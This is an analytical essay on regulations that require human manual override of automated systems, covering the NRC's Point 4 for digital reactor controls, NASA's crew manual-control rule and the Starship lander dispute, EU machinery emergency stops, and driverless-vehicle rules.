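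*Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that the worries behind the 1993 policy were out of date. In the early 1990s nuclear plants had little experience with digital controls, and few standards existed for developing their software. Thirty years later, aircraft, cars and chemical plants relied on digital controls for safety. One utility had cut the rate of reactor shutdowns associated with certain controls by 74% to 95% after replacing them with digital ones.

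Those figures are good evidence that digital equipment can improve a plant, but they concern feedwater and turbine controls, which run all the time and whose failures soon become obvious. A protection system may go years without a real emergency, so a drop in unwanted shutdowns is weak evidence of how often it would fail to act in one.

Campbell's argument about design errors is stronger. Research on events at nuclear plants found that the leading contributor was engineers specifying the wrong behavior in the requirements. If two different systems follow the same wrong specification, both will do the wrong thing. A person serving as the backup might notice that the specified response makes no sense, although an operator who follows a procedure based on the same mistake will not. Campbell added that separate systems bring cost and complexity, which delay the replacement of obsolete equipment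 and can themselves cause errors.

The institute's sample policy had three points and no equivalent of Point 4. It listed manual action as one measure applicants could use against a shared failure where their analysis called for it. At the November meeting, Campbell agreed that any manual action a plant relied on after a shared failure should not depend on the faulty system. The dispute was over controls that the plant's analysis did not rely on.

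Samir Darbali of the NRC's staff told the meeting that some companies envisioned a control room in which one software system ran every screen. The staff did not object to screens but wanted the manual controls to run on different software. Darbali also noted that all recently approved designs met Point 4, including the AP1000 and NuScale control rooms. Designers can therefore comply, but the approvals don't show how much it costs them.

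### The advisory committee's doubts

Dorman had conceded that nobody had enough experience to put a trustworthy probability on a shared software failure. José March-Leuba, a member of the advisory committee, asked how the staff could then trust an estimate of risk, since calculating one means multiplying by that probability. The staff replied that applicants could use a probability that everyone would accept as too high, such as 0.1. If the plant was safe enough on that assumption, applicants would not need to know the true figure.

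The reply is sound if the figure really is too high. Carte then mentioned estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 for shared failures of sensors and valves in the oil and gas industry, and March-Leuba answered that a cautious figure would then have to be 0.2 or 0.25. The two may have been discussing different quantities. Oil and gas engineers usually quote the share of component failures that affect several components at once. If a component fails once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of its failures are shared, the chance of a shared failure on any given demand is about 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 10.

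Another member, Charles Brown, worried that if an applicant claimed its system was too good to fail, the staff would have to prove the opposite to reject it. A fixed requirement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave the controls out. Brown had also once seen a manual backup prevent severe consequences, and thought the committee would struggle to accept a design without an adequate one, whatever the circumstances. That experience cannot show how often manual backups help, but his worry about the burden of proof does not depend on it.

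To act by hand, operators have to detect the failure, diagnose it, find the right procedure, carry it out and check that it worked. Gregory Halnon asked whether the staff examined all these steps or only the time available. Carte said human-factors specialists reviewed the operators' part. Halnon also asked whether better digital systems would ever qualify for an exception, and Darbali answered that the staff was not yet comfortable with that.

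The discussion came closest to stating a principle when Darbali said that digital systems should not be able to "take control of the facility away from the operator", even in conditions nobody had anticipated. March-Leuba compared such a loss of control to an autopilot fighting the pilot, and asked whether there was any safety function for which locking out the operator would be reasonable. Darbali could not think of one. But Carte later described Point 4 as a way to ensure that equipment worked when needed, and said it might sometimes be possible to show that manual controls need not be separate.

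In its letter, the committee endorsed the proposal as reasonable and called manual backups that do not depend on software an important principle. It listed them alongside redundancy and the independence of channels, so "principle" here means a rule of good engineering rather than something owed to operators or the public.

### What the commissioners changed

The commissioners approved the proposal on 25 May 2023 and edited all four points. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows their changes to the staff's text.

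| | Staff proposal, 2022 | Commission's decision, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate manual controls | Applicants "shall" provide them | Applicants "must" provide them |
| Functions covered | Critical safety functions | "Risk-informed" critical safety functions |
| How to depart from Point 4 | Request an exemption or an approved alternative | Propose another approach if the plant has "a commensurate level of safety" |
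| Where the policy applies | The two existing licensing routes | Every licensing route |

The new option made a practical difference because it turned a departure from the rule into one way to comply with it. Replacing "shall" with "must" had no practical effect. The staff had rejected the industry's request to make Point 4 risk-informed, but the commissioners granted much of it. They also let applicants use risk estimates to decide which functions were critical.

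In July, Veil (2023) told the NRC's reactor staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that any part of the 1993 decision the commissioners had not changed remained in force. The separate controls therefore still did not have to be hardwired. This settled a question the advisory committee had asked to have clarified.

### How reviewers apply the policy

For Point 4, the 2024 review guide requires the applicant to show, through a human-factors process, that the operators' actions are feasible and reliable. Operators need approved procedures and training. The controls must be in the main control room and must connect to the safety equipment beyond the point where a software fault could block the signal. A control that operators could not use in time would fail the review even if it were separate from the software.

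If an applicant proposes something else, even a design without manual control, reviewers ask whether the plant is as safe as it would be if operators could still start and monitor the critical functions. Most of the criteria still apply if the applicant only moves the controls to another room. The draft guide had not allowed controls elsewhere to satisfy Point 4. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that this contradicted the commissioners, and the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* records that the staff disagreed but changed the passage.

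For the third point, reviewers can use numerical thresholds. A shared failure is not "risk significant" if it adds less than 1 in a million a year to the chance of core damage and less than 1 in 10 million a year to the chance of a large early release of radioactivity. The simplest method is to assume that the software will fail, which avoids having to estimate its reliability. Suppose an accident that requires the digital system happens once in 1,000 years, and the plant's other defenses fail in one such accident in 2,000. Even if the software always fails, the added chance of core damage is only 1 in 2 million a year. If the added chance of a large release is also below its threshold, the applicant needs no special backup.

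The institute wanted reviewers to accept best estimates of the software's failure rate as well, because combining several cautious assumptions can greatly exaggerate a risk. The staff answered that the available data could not support such estimates, but said it might consider them if experience improved.

The guide also exempts an applicant from the whole policy, including Point 4, if the applicant shows that a shared failure needs no further consideration, for instance because the system has enough internal diversity or is simple enough to test thoroughly. The older standards still require manual controls in ordinary plants, but those controls no longer have to be separate from the software.

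### Reactors that need no operator

Some advanced reactors would stay safe for a long time after an accident without any operator action, because natural circulation or heat loss through the walls would cool the fuel. At the 2022 meeting, Charles Brown noticed that a draft of Part 53, new licensing rules written with such reactors in mind, left out the manual-control requirements of the older standards. The commissioners filled much of that gap when they decided to apply the digital policy to every licensing route.

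The NRC's October 2024 proposal for Part 53 went further in reducing the operators' role. It described a class of plants that would not rely on people to limit the consequences of an accident and whose safety features no credible human error could defeat. Operators at these plants would not need the individual licenses that reactor operators now hold, but they would still need to be able to shut the reactor down.

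Under the proposal, operators could stop the nuclear reaction, which is nearly always safe, but designers would have to prevent them from defeating the cooling. Similarly, the FAA's conditions for stall protection always let a pilot lower the nose but not raise it too far.

These plants are also the ones most likely to use the new option in Point 4. Their designers can show that the fuel stays cool even if the whole digital system fails. A conventional reactor needs pumps and valves to operate within minutes or hours of some accidents, so its designers would find it much harder to show that separate manual controls add nothing.

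### Where cost may count

American law distinguishes the protection a nuclear plant must provide from improvements beyond it. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 the NRC adopted a backfit rule, which limits the changes it can impose on plants already licensed or approved. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the rule let the agency consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

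A federal appeals court agreed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) and struck the rule down. It held that the NRC may not consider cost in setting the level of adequate protection, but may do so when requiring anything more. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989. Under that version, an improvement must bring a substantial increase in safety that justifies its cost, unless adequate protection requires it.

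Suppose the NRC considers a plant adequately safe if the chance of a major release is below 1 in 100,000 a year. One plant's chance is 1.5 in 100,000, and a $200 million manual control panel would reduce it to 0.8 in 100,000. If a release would cost $100 billion, the panel would avoid an expected $28 million of harm over 40 years, far less than its price. The owner must still install it or find another way to reach the required level. A second panel that lowered the chance from 0.8 to 0.7 in 100,000 would avoid an expected $4 million of harm over the same period. If that panel cost $10 million, the NRC could not require it under the ordinary test.

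The first panel is mandatory regardless of cost, but only because it reduces risk. If better evidence showed that operators would misuse it and raise the chance of a release to 1.6 in 100,000, the panel could not be necessary for adequate protection. A duty that applies regardless of cost is therefore not necessarily value-based. It only stops the owner from trading safety for money. The British test of gross disproportion still allows that trade when the cost is high enough.

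The NRC relies on its regulations and on case-by-case judgment to decide what counts as adequate protection. It has never defined the term by a single number like the one in the example, and the court did not require it to. Its view can also change. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered American plants to obtain portable equipment for cooling the fuel if they lost all power, and treated this as necessary for adequate protection. People must connect and run much of that equipment, but the NRC ordered it because an extreme flood or earthquake could disable the installed systems.

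Point 4 is hard to classify as either necessary for adequate protection or an addition to it. The staff told the advisory committee that Point 4 ensured public health and safety. The industry replied that the rest of the policy already gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The NRC classes shared software failures as "beyond design-basis" events, which it considers too unlikely for a plant's basic design to cover in full, and it accepts ordinary equipment as protection against them. It applies the policy when a company seeks approval for a new design or a digital upgrade, so it has not had to justify ordering every existing plant to install separate controls.

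The backfit rule also separates the level of safety from the means of reaching it. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the owner can ordinarily choose among them, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to prescribe one. The 2023 version of Point 4 similarly lets an applicant choose a cheaper design as long as the plant is comparably safe.

### A precaution from the start

Some of the language around Point 4 sounds like a principle of human control. Darbali's statement that automation should not take the plant away from its operators could appear in a pilots' association's position paper. Charles Brown came close to demanding a manual backup in all circumstances. Until 2023 the policy made no exception for a plant that was equally safe without a manual backup.

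However, the reasons given for Point 4 suggest that it is a precaution. It requires manual controls to be separate because software might fail in a way that nobody predicted, and the staff defended it by saying that nobody could estimate how often such failures would happen. Neither Dorman's paper nor the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards appeals to responsibility, consent or dignity. If operators or the public were owed control, they would still be owed it after the software had been thoroughly tested, yet Point 4 does not apply to a system that passes the tests in the 2024 guide.

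Requiring separate manual controls is also a better precaution than most, because a wrongful start does so little harm that we don't need to know exactly how often operators would make one. Proof that the controls caused more deaths than they prevented would still defeat the case for them. Since 2023, an applicant has been able to present such proof as a way of satisfying Point 4, instead of needing special permission to leave the controls out.

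## Crewed spacecraft: a manual control rule and its waivers

A reactor designer can now satisfy the NRC by showing that a plant without separate manual controls has a commensurate level of safety. NASA gives companies that build spacecraft for its astronauts less freedom. It requires that the crew be able to steer in nearly every phase of flight, and a company needs a waiver to leave this out. NASA granted SpaceX a waiver for its Crew Dragon capsule, and SpaceX may ask for another for the version of Starship meant to land astronauts on the Moon.

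### Human-rating and the override rule

Human-rating is NASA's certification for spacecraft that carry people. The Administrator grants it before the first crewed flight, for a defined set of missions. The technical requirements are in NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA (2023) copied from an older directive without changing their substance. NASA left many of its experts' comments for a later revision, which is meant to fit its Moon and Mars plans and its partnerships with companies.

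A human-rated spacecraft must protect its crew and make good use of their abilities. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control it wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort (an early return to Earth). They do not need a separate control for every part. For example, a designer can provide a throttle, because nobody could work all the valves that meter propellant to an engine.

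Section 4.4.2 requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as software that starts an abort, when the change to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event. Taken literally, this condition concerns only the moment of transfer. It does not require that crews who take over do better than the automation on average, so a spacecraft could comply even if its override led to more deaths than it prevented.

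Other requirements limit the harm an operator can do. For example, a single inadvertent action must not cause a catastrophe, even if something else has already failed. This protects against someone pressing the wrong switch, but not against a crew that deliberately takes over because it has misunderstood the situation, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

During launch, the automation must start an abort by itself if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person might be too slow. The crew and mission control must each be able to start one too, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Under section 4.4.2, the crew can also block an automatic abort. This is much more dangerous than starting one, because blocking a necessary abort would probably kill the crew, while a needless abort ends the mission and puts them through a risky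 escape.

### What counts as manual control

Section 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points). In its rationale, NASA calls control of the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival". The most robust design has an independent flight control system that bypasses whatever has failed. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automated guidance, which computes the path, and give commands directly to the flight control system, which carries them out. They must be able to fly any path that system can fly.

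Choosing from options that the guidance software offers does not count as manual control. Suppose the software proposes three landing sites on the Moon, but its estimate of the lander's position is off by a kilometer. All three sites may be dangerous, and the crew could land somewhere else only if it could steer. In the minimum design, a fault in the flight control system could still disable the automation and the crew's controls together.

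When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, NASA requires only that the crew be able to tell it to hold, continue or back away. These commands are enough because a spacecraft in orbit can usually stop its approach safely, whereas a lander running low on fuel above the Moon cannot hover for long.

The rule's one written exception is that manual control is unnecessary during the atmospheric part of a launch from Earth if structural and thermal limits cancel its benefits. For roughly the first 100,000 feet, a rocket has to stay close to a path that keeps loads and heating within those limits. The crew typically cannot find that path without the automated guidance, so they would only be copying the computer's instructions by hand. The rule also doesn't apply when there is nothing to steer, as when a capsule hangs from its parachutes.

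Besides a working control stick, crews need a way to tell what the spacecraft is doing. NASA requires displays, windows or other instruments that show them this, and checks these in a cockpit. An undamaged spacecraft must also score 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate, from 1 (best) to 10, how easy a craft is to fly. These requirements raise h, the chance that a person who needs to intervene will succeed.

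### Why a safety figure is not enough

NASA also sets numerical limits on the chance of losing a crew, but a spacecraft that meets them still needs the prescribed features. The calculations depend on assumptions and are uncertain, so NASA considers the results "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". A company must also identify the main risks, explain how it controls them, supply test data and show how well the crew could survive an accident. NASA accepts that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, so the spacecraft must have some way to limit the harm if the software does.

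The usual reply to this precautionary justification is that nobody can calculate how well a crew would fly in an emergency either. That reply is weaker for a new spacecraft than for an airliner, because the spacecraft's automation has flown so little. Suppose an automatic lunar landing goes fatally wrong once in 100 attempts and the crew could prevent half of these accidents. Manual control then breaks even if crews cause a fatal accident by wrongly taking over in about 1 in 200 landings. The break-even rate in the worked example for certified automation was 8 in ten million operations, so astronauts could make far more mistakes than airline pilots and still improve their chances. This margin shrinks as the automation improves, but NASA would need about 30,000 landings without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 go wrong.

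### How the rule changed from 1998 to 2008

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a historical review from 2011, compares four versions of the rule.

| Year | When the crew must be able to take manual control |
|---|---|
| 1998 | In all phases of flight |
| 2003 | On ascent, where structural, thermal and performance margins allow |
| 2005 | In all phases, when a person can stay within those margins without causing death or permanent disability |
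| 2008 | Always, except in atmospheric ascent when structural and thermal margins cancel the benefits |

The review describes the rule as relatively unchanged, which is fair for launches after 1998, but the last two versions differ in an important way for other phases. Under the 2005 wording, a company could have argued that the rule did not require manual control for landing because no person could land its spacecraft within the margins. The 2008 wording, still in force, limits the exception to ascent from Earth, so a company with the same argument now has to ask for a waiver.

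According to the review, the three subjects that always cause the most argument are manual control, fault tolerance and crew escape. For each, some engineers would prefer a reliability target that designers could meet however they liked, while others want NASA to prescribe particular features. In 2011, NASA held that prescribing some features was still appropriate because nobody could validate the analysis behind a reliability target.

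NASA had tried such a target in its 1998 requirements, which called for a probability above 99% that crews would return safely over the whole life of a program. For a program of 100 flights, this means a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per flight. By comparison, the space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights. Studies for a proposed successor, the Orbital Space Plane, indicated that the target probably could not be met, and engineers found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would face in a launch abort. NASA dropped the figure in 2003.

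NASA has also moved from prescribing features to analyzing whether a vehicle needs them. The shuttle carried a fifth computer with independently written software in case one error stopped the other four. In 2003, NASA made independent backup software a requirement for steering during ascent and reentry. Engineers later studied two new vehicles and decided that the Orion capsule needed it but the Ares rocket did not, partly because its flight was so short. The 2008 version of NASA's requirements no longer calls for backup software in every case.

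Astronauts sometimes wanted fewer safeguards. The 2003 rules required that no two human errors of any kind be able to kill or permanently disable someone. NASA's Crew Office objected that some of the resulting protections on the International Space Station did little for safety and led to other errors by making systems more complicated. NASA narrowed the rule to inadvertent actions, and in 2008 reduced the minimum number a system had to tolerate from two to one.

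The review also reports that crews could manually steer every American launch vehicle developed for human flight, including the Saturn rockets and the shuttle, but never had in flight. A flight rule prohibited manual steering during the shuttle's first 90 seconds of flight. This record is limited evidence against manual steering, because there had been only about 150 such launches and crews might still need it as often as once in 50. The physical limits on a rocket's path are a better reason for the exception.

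### The dispute over Starship

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers for Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. In March 2026, the agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published the audit *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*. The auditors wrote that human-rating requires manual control "during all phases of flight", as quoted in *The Mars Tax*, a Space Review article critical of Starship. This phrase is closer to the 1998 wording than to the current one, but the difference does not affect a lunar landing.

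NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the "intent" of the requirement, according to the audit as quoted by ArcaMax. The Space Review describes the dispute as being about whether the crew has enough manual options, so SpaceX could be offering some control that NASA considers insufficient. For example, a lander might let its crew choose another site or abort the descent. Under NASA's standard, choosing a site would not count as manual control if the crew could select only from sites the software proposed.

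The coverage of the audit does not give SpaceX's reasons, but one can imagine a reasonable case for its design. Starship will stand 171 feet tall on the Moon, with the crew near the top, so astronauts would have to judge slopes and boulders from more than 100 feet above the ground. Sensors near the base might do this better, and a crew that distrusted the automation could still abort. NASA already requires landers to be able to abort a descent without help from Earth. But NASA treats complete abort coverage as a goal and lets the program decide its extent. If an abort were impossible just before touchdown, a crew without manual control could not correct the automation.

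The auditors reported that NASA's tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". They warned that astronauts might be less able to intervene, which could lead to the loss of the crew. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that they were also concerned about timing. If the two sides did not agree before the critical design review, at which engineers settle the detailed design, either automation might become the only way to land or SpaceX might have to make large changes late in the project. The auditors thought this made it more likely that SpaceX would request a waiver to stay on schedule. Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions about manual control.

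NASA's limit for the chance of losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40 on the first two landing missions, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. New Space Economy reports in a summary of the audit that Starship meets this limit on current estimates. It also reports that early Apollo and shuttle flights were riskier than NASA believed at the time, which is a good reason not to let SpaceX leave out manual control on the basis of the estimate alone.

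### The Apollo landings as evidence

The auditors supported the requirement by pointing out that crews had to use backup manual controls in all six Apollo landings. On the first, the automatic system was steering the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong saw the danger, which the system could not detect, and flew on to smoother ground.

The other landings are weaker evidence. No crew let the computer fly all the way to touchdown, so nobody knows how often it would have failed. Six successes are also too small a sample to show much about how reliable the astronauts were. Even if crews crashed in nearly 40% of landings, they would still have about a 5% chance of six successes in a row.

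*Apollo Lunar Landing Experience Report* (Eppler, 2023), a study for designers of new landers, lists the belief that the crew did all the flying as a misconception. In the final descent, the commander typically tilted the craft by hand and set its rate of descent, while the computer adjusted the engine's thrust. The Apollo record is therefore evidence for combining a person's judgment with automation. A modern lander can carry sensors that detect boulders, which would remove part of Armstrong's advantage.

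NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* describes a trend toward automatic modes as the agency gained experience. Engineers rewrote the programs for orbital rendezvous to need much less input from the crew. The pilot could still monitor the automation and apply a backup solution if it went wrong. This suggests that designers should gain experience before reducing the crew's role, but not that they need to remove the crew's controls.

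Simulators can supply some of the missing evidence. Dugan, Bailey and colleagues describe NASA research that uses a simulator to give designers data for deciding how much manual control astronauts should have when landing on the Moon. Such research can help to estimate h for trained astronauts, but the crew of a real lander may be less prepared. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was concerned that delays to Starship would leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on its controls. If so, SpaceX could meet the manual control requirement without making the landing much safer.

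### The Crew Dragon waiver

NASA has already waived the manual control requirement once for SpaceX, for the Crew Dragon capsule that carries astronauts to the space station. The crew still had a way to steer, and Doug Hurley flew the capsule by touchscreen during a test on its first crewed flight in 2020. But Crew Dragon has performed all its dockings autonomously, according to ArcaMax.

The auditors distinguished this case from Starship because SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version of Dragon before flying people. Cargo capsules had reached the station 20 times by the first crewed flight. But the station's robotic arm caught those capsules, whereas Crew Dragon docks by itself, which it first did on an uncrewed test in 2019. Twenty successes also rule out only a failure rate above about 15%. The cargo flights were probably most useful for helping engineers find faults and learn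 how the capsule behaved.

Manual control can be valuable as a spacecraft approaches the International Space Station, even though the craft can usually stop, back away and try again, which gives its crew time to get help. Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters as it neared the station in June 2024, and its commander, Barry Wilmore, steered manually while controllers on the ground worked to restore the thrusters. Starliner was on its first crewed flight, when unexpected failures are most likely.

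Starship will have much less relevant experience when it first lands astronauts on the Moon. SpaceX must complete one uncrewed landing beforehand. For someone with no other evidence, one success would still leave about a 1 in 3 chance that the next landing would fail. Engineers will have a lot of other evidence, but the test will not fully match the crewed mission. NASA does not require the test lander to carry the life support system, airlock or elevator, so it will not weigh the same as the crewed lander.

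The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. The clearest lesson is that cargo flights came before the crewed ones, so a failure on those earlier flights would have killed nobody. The equivalent for Starship would be to land it on the Moon many times without a crew before considering a waiver.

### Developments since the audit

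NASA changed its plans just before the audit appeared. Artemis III, originally planned as the first landing, will now test one or both landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV is to land in 2028. In a May 2026 article, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, the Inspector General's office still described the disagreement over manual control as unresolved.

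Starship has since gained flight experience. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, though SpaceX ended the flight early for safety (Scripps News, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). On 14 November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught another Starship after it had completed 14 orbits. The booster from the same launch had lost engine power too soon on its way back. Its guidance system detected that it was out of position and diverted it toward the Gulf of Mexico (Greenwood, *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, 2026).

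These flights are evidence for SpaceX's automation, which steered one vehicle precisely and detected that another could not land safely. But both were returning to a tower whose position SpaceX knew exactly, and the booster could fall into the sea if a landing was unsafe. A lunar lander has to find safe ground near the Moon's south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees and NASA's landers need to tolerate only 8 degrees. If it aborts a landing, it also has to carry its crew back to orbit.

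NASA's outside safety advisers remain concerned about the mission as a whole. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) reported that in October the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV. The next day, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026) reported that NASA would not choose between the two landers until testing made the choice obvious. Having two candidates should make it easier for NASA to refuse a waiver, if Blue Origin's lander is ready and has adequate manual controls.

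### Evidence, schedule and the astronauts' claim

NASA requires manual control but allows exceptions when there is evidence that manual control brings little benefit. The exception for launches explicitly gives this reason, and the flight experience behind the Crew Dragon waiver is consistent with it. A waiver for Starship after a long series of safe automatic landings would follow the same reasoning, but one granted because the launch date was close would not, since a deadline is no evidence that the crew can do without the controls.

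Astronauts have a better claim on principle to manual control than airline pilots do, because the two astronauts in a lander would mostly be risking their own lives. They could reasonably ask for manual control even if it made the landing somewhat more dangerous. NASA does not make this argument. It justifies the rule on grounds of survival, and in defining human-rating it values the crew's involvement for improving safety and the mission's chance of success.

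The standard comes closest to requiring consent when designers cannot provide a backup for a hazard. Such a hazard can be exempted from the usual requirement only if the director of the Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based, agrees "for crew risk acceptance". If tests proved that manual control by astronauts caused more fatal landings than it prevented, NASA could waive the manual control requirement without contradicting any of the stated reasons for it. Astronauts who still wanted manual control would have to argue that they had the right to take the risk.

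## Road vehicles, machinery and AI products: duties that vary with risk

Astronauts train for years on the controls they may need, and they know the risk they are taking. A warehouse worker who reaches for a stop button may have had an hour's training, and a passenger in a driverless taxi has usually had none. Laws for products such as warehouse machines and driverless taxis tend to give people simpler powers to intervene than a pilot has. These powers vary with the danger, and some laws no longer require anyone to be present to use them.

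### The emergency stop

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop device that lets people avert danger. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must work in every operating mode. After someone presses it, the machine must stay stopped until a person releases the device, and the release must not restart the machine.

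Portable machines that people hold or guide by hand are exempt from the emergency stop requirement. So are machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger requires. Suppose a heavy grinding wheel takes 40 seconds to run down after the worker presses the ordinary stop button. An emergency stop that only cut the power would take as long, so the manufacturer could leave it out. If the manufacturer could connect the emergency stop to a brake that halts the wheel in five seconds, the exception would not apply.

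The exception depends on risk and does not mention cost, unlike the British test of gross disproportion. It also does not mention the harm a needless stop can do, such as making a crane's load swing. The regulation addresses this through design, by requiring the device to stop the hazard "without creating additional risks". The crane's designer could have the motor slow the load before the power goes off.

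Emergency stops must supplement other safeguards, not replace them. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave out a guard on the assumption that workers will reach the button in time, the kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots and MCAS. This rule matters because the international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, sets no minimum for h, the chance that a worker notices the danger and presses the button in time, although it in effect allows the stop's circuit no more than about three dangerous failures in a million hours.

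### Machines that move and learn by themselves

The Machinery Regulation adds rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse carts, which work without an operator's constant attention. Where relevant, a person must be able to supervise the machine remotely, and it must not run while remote supervision is off. The supervisor can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working.

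This is much less than manual control. A supervisor who sees that a cart is about to hit someone can stop it but cannot steer it around them. The cart's safety functions must also keep working while it follows the supervisor's orders, so a mistaken order to start should not make it hit a colleague. The main protection is a fence around the machine, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both.

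Under the regulation, machines that can change their own behavior by learning must stay within a defined task and space. They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. It must also be possible "at all times to correct" them to keep them safe. The regulation does not specify whether a worker must be able to do this on the spot, which would be an override, or whether an engineer could do it later by changing the software. It also restricts operators, who may not change settings if the change could be dangerous.

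Designers must avoid giving operators "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Murphy (2026), in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Until then manufacturers follow a 2006 directive, which already contains the emergency stop duty and both exceptions. The two laws will not overlap, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV NORD, so the date a machine goes on the market determines which one it must meet.

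An outside body will have to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. The European Commission can extend this requirement to other dangerous categories on the precautionary ground that the methods for assessing their risks are uncertain. Industry groups asked to postpone the AI provisions by at least two years, and the European Trade Union Confederation objected. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the groups dropped this request in 2026 without giving a reason.

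### From a driver in every car to cars without one

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted automated systems if they met international technical rules, or if the driver could override them or switch them off. An automated system could therefore be lawful because it had an override, without evidence that the override prevented accidents.

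A further amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's technical and traffic rules. Each country can now allow cars that nobody is able to take over to drive on its own roads.

The technical rules have changed in the same direction. United Nations rules for systems that only assist a driver still expect the driver to be in control at all times. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, allows a car to drive itself in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The driver can take over by turning the wheel, but the system may weaken or suppress that input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

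On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

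According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft requires an automated system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers have to support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The standard compares the system with a human driver and does not test whether an override would make the car safer. Suppose careful drivers have ten crashes over some distance and the automation has six. The car would meet the standard whether an override reduced its crashes to five or raised them to seven.

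Some automated driving systems still rely on a "fallback user", a person who may have to take over. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes proposed guidance on preparing and testing these users. Under the proposals, the car would keep giving them enough information to take over, for instance through lights or dashboard colors. Manufacturers would test a range of likely users, not just engineers, and explain how they chose the number of participants.

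In April 2026, a European Commission proposal removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing the fallback response. The number of users tested matters because, even if 60 people all take over successfully, a manufacturer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of users would fail.

The drafting group has left remote assistance for a later version and listed the rules on deactivating the system among those that need more work. Its guidance also considers how a car should respond to the police. A manufacturer could arrange for someone to intervene remotely or for the officer to drive, so the person who overrides the car may be a stranger to its owner.

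### Vehicles without steering wheels or pedals

Many older vehicle rules assume a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs reports that industry groups have proposed changing the UN steering regulation so that authorities can approve automated vehicles that have no manual controls. By June 2026, experts had submitted 92 proposals to adapt 88 regulations to automated driving, according to its *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*.

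The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The brake standard for cars was written for brakes with a foot control. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) studied 81 such standards to see how they apply to new designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, and has since begun work on other standards.

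A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet a standard can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four possible grounds. One is that the standard would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Because the test concerns overall safety, a manufacturer can make up for a missing brake pedal with better automation.

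The claim that driverless cars are as safe as ordinary ones is easier to test than a similar claim about aircraft, because fatal car crashes are much more common. If ordinary vehicles have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take two years. But if the vehicles need an exemption to operate commercially, their manufacturer cannot collect that evidence before applying for it.

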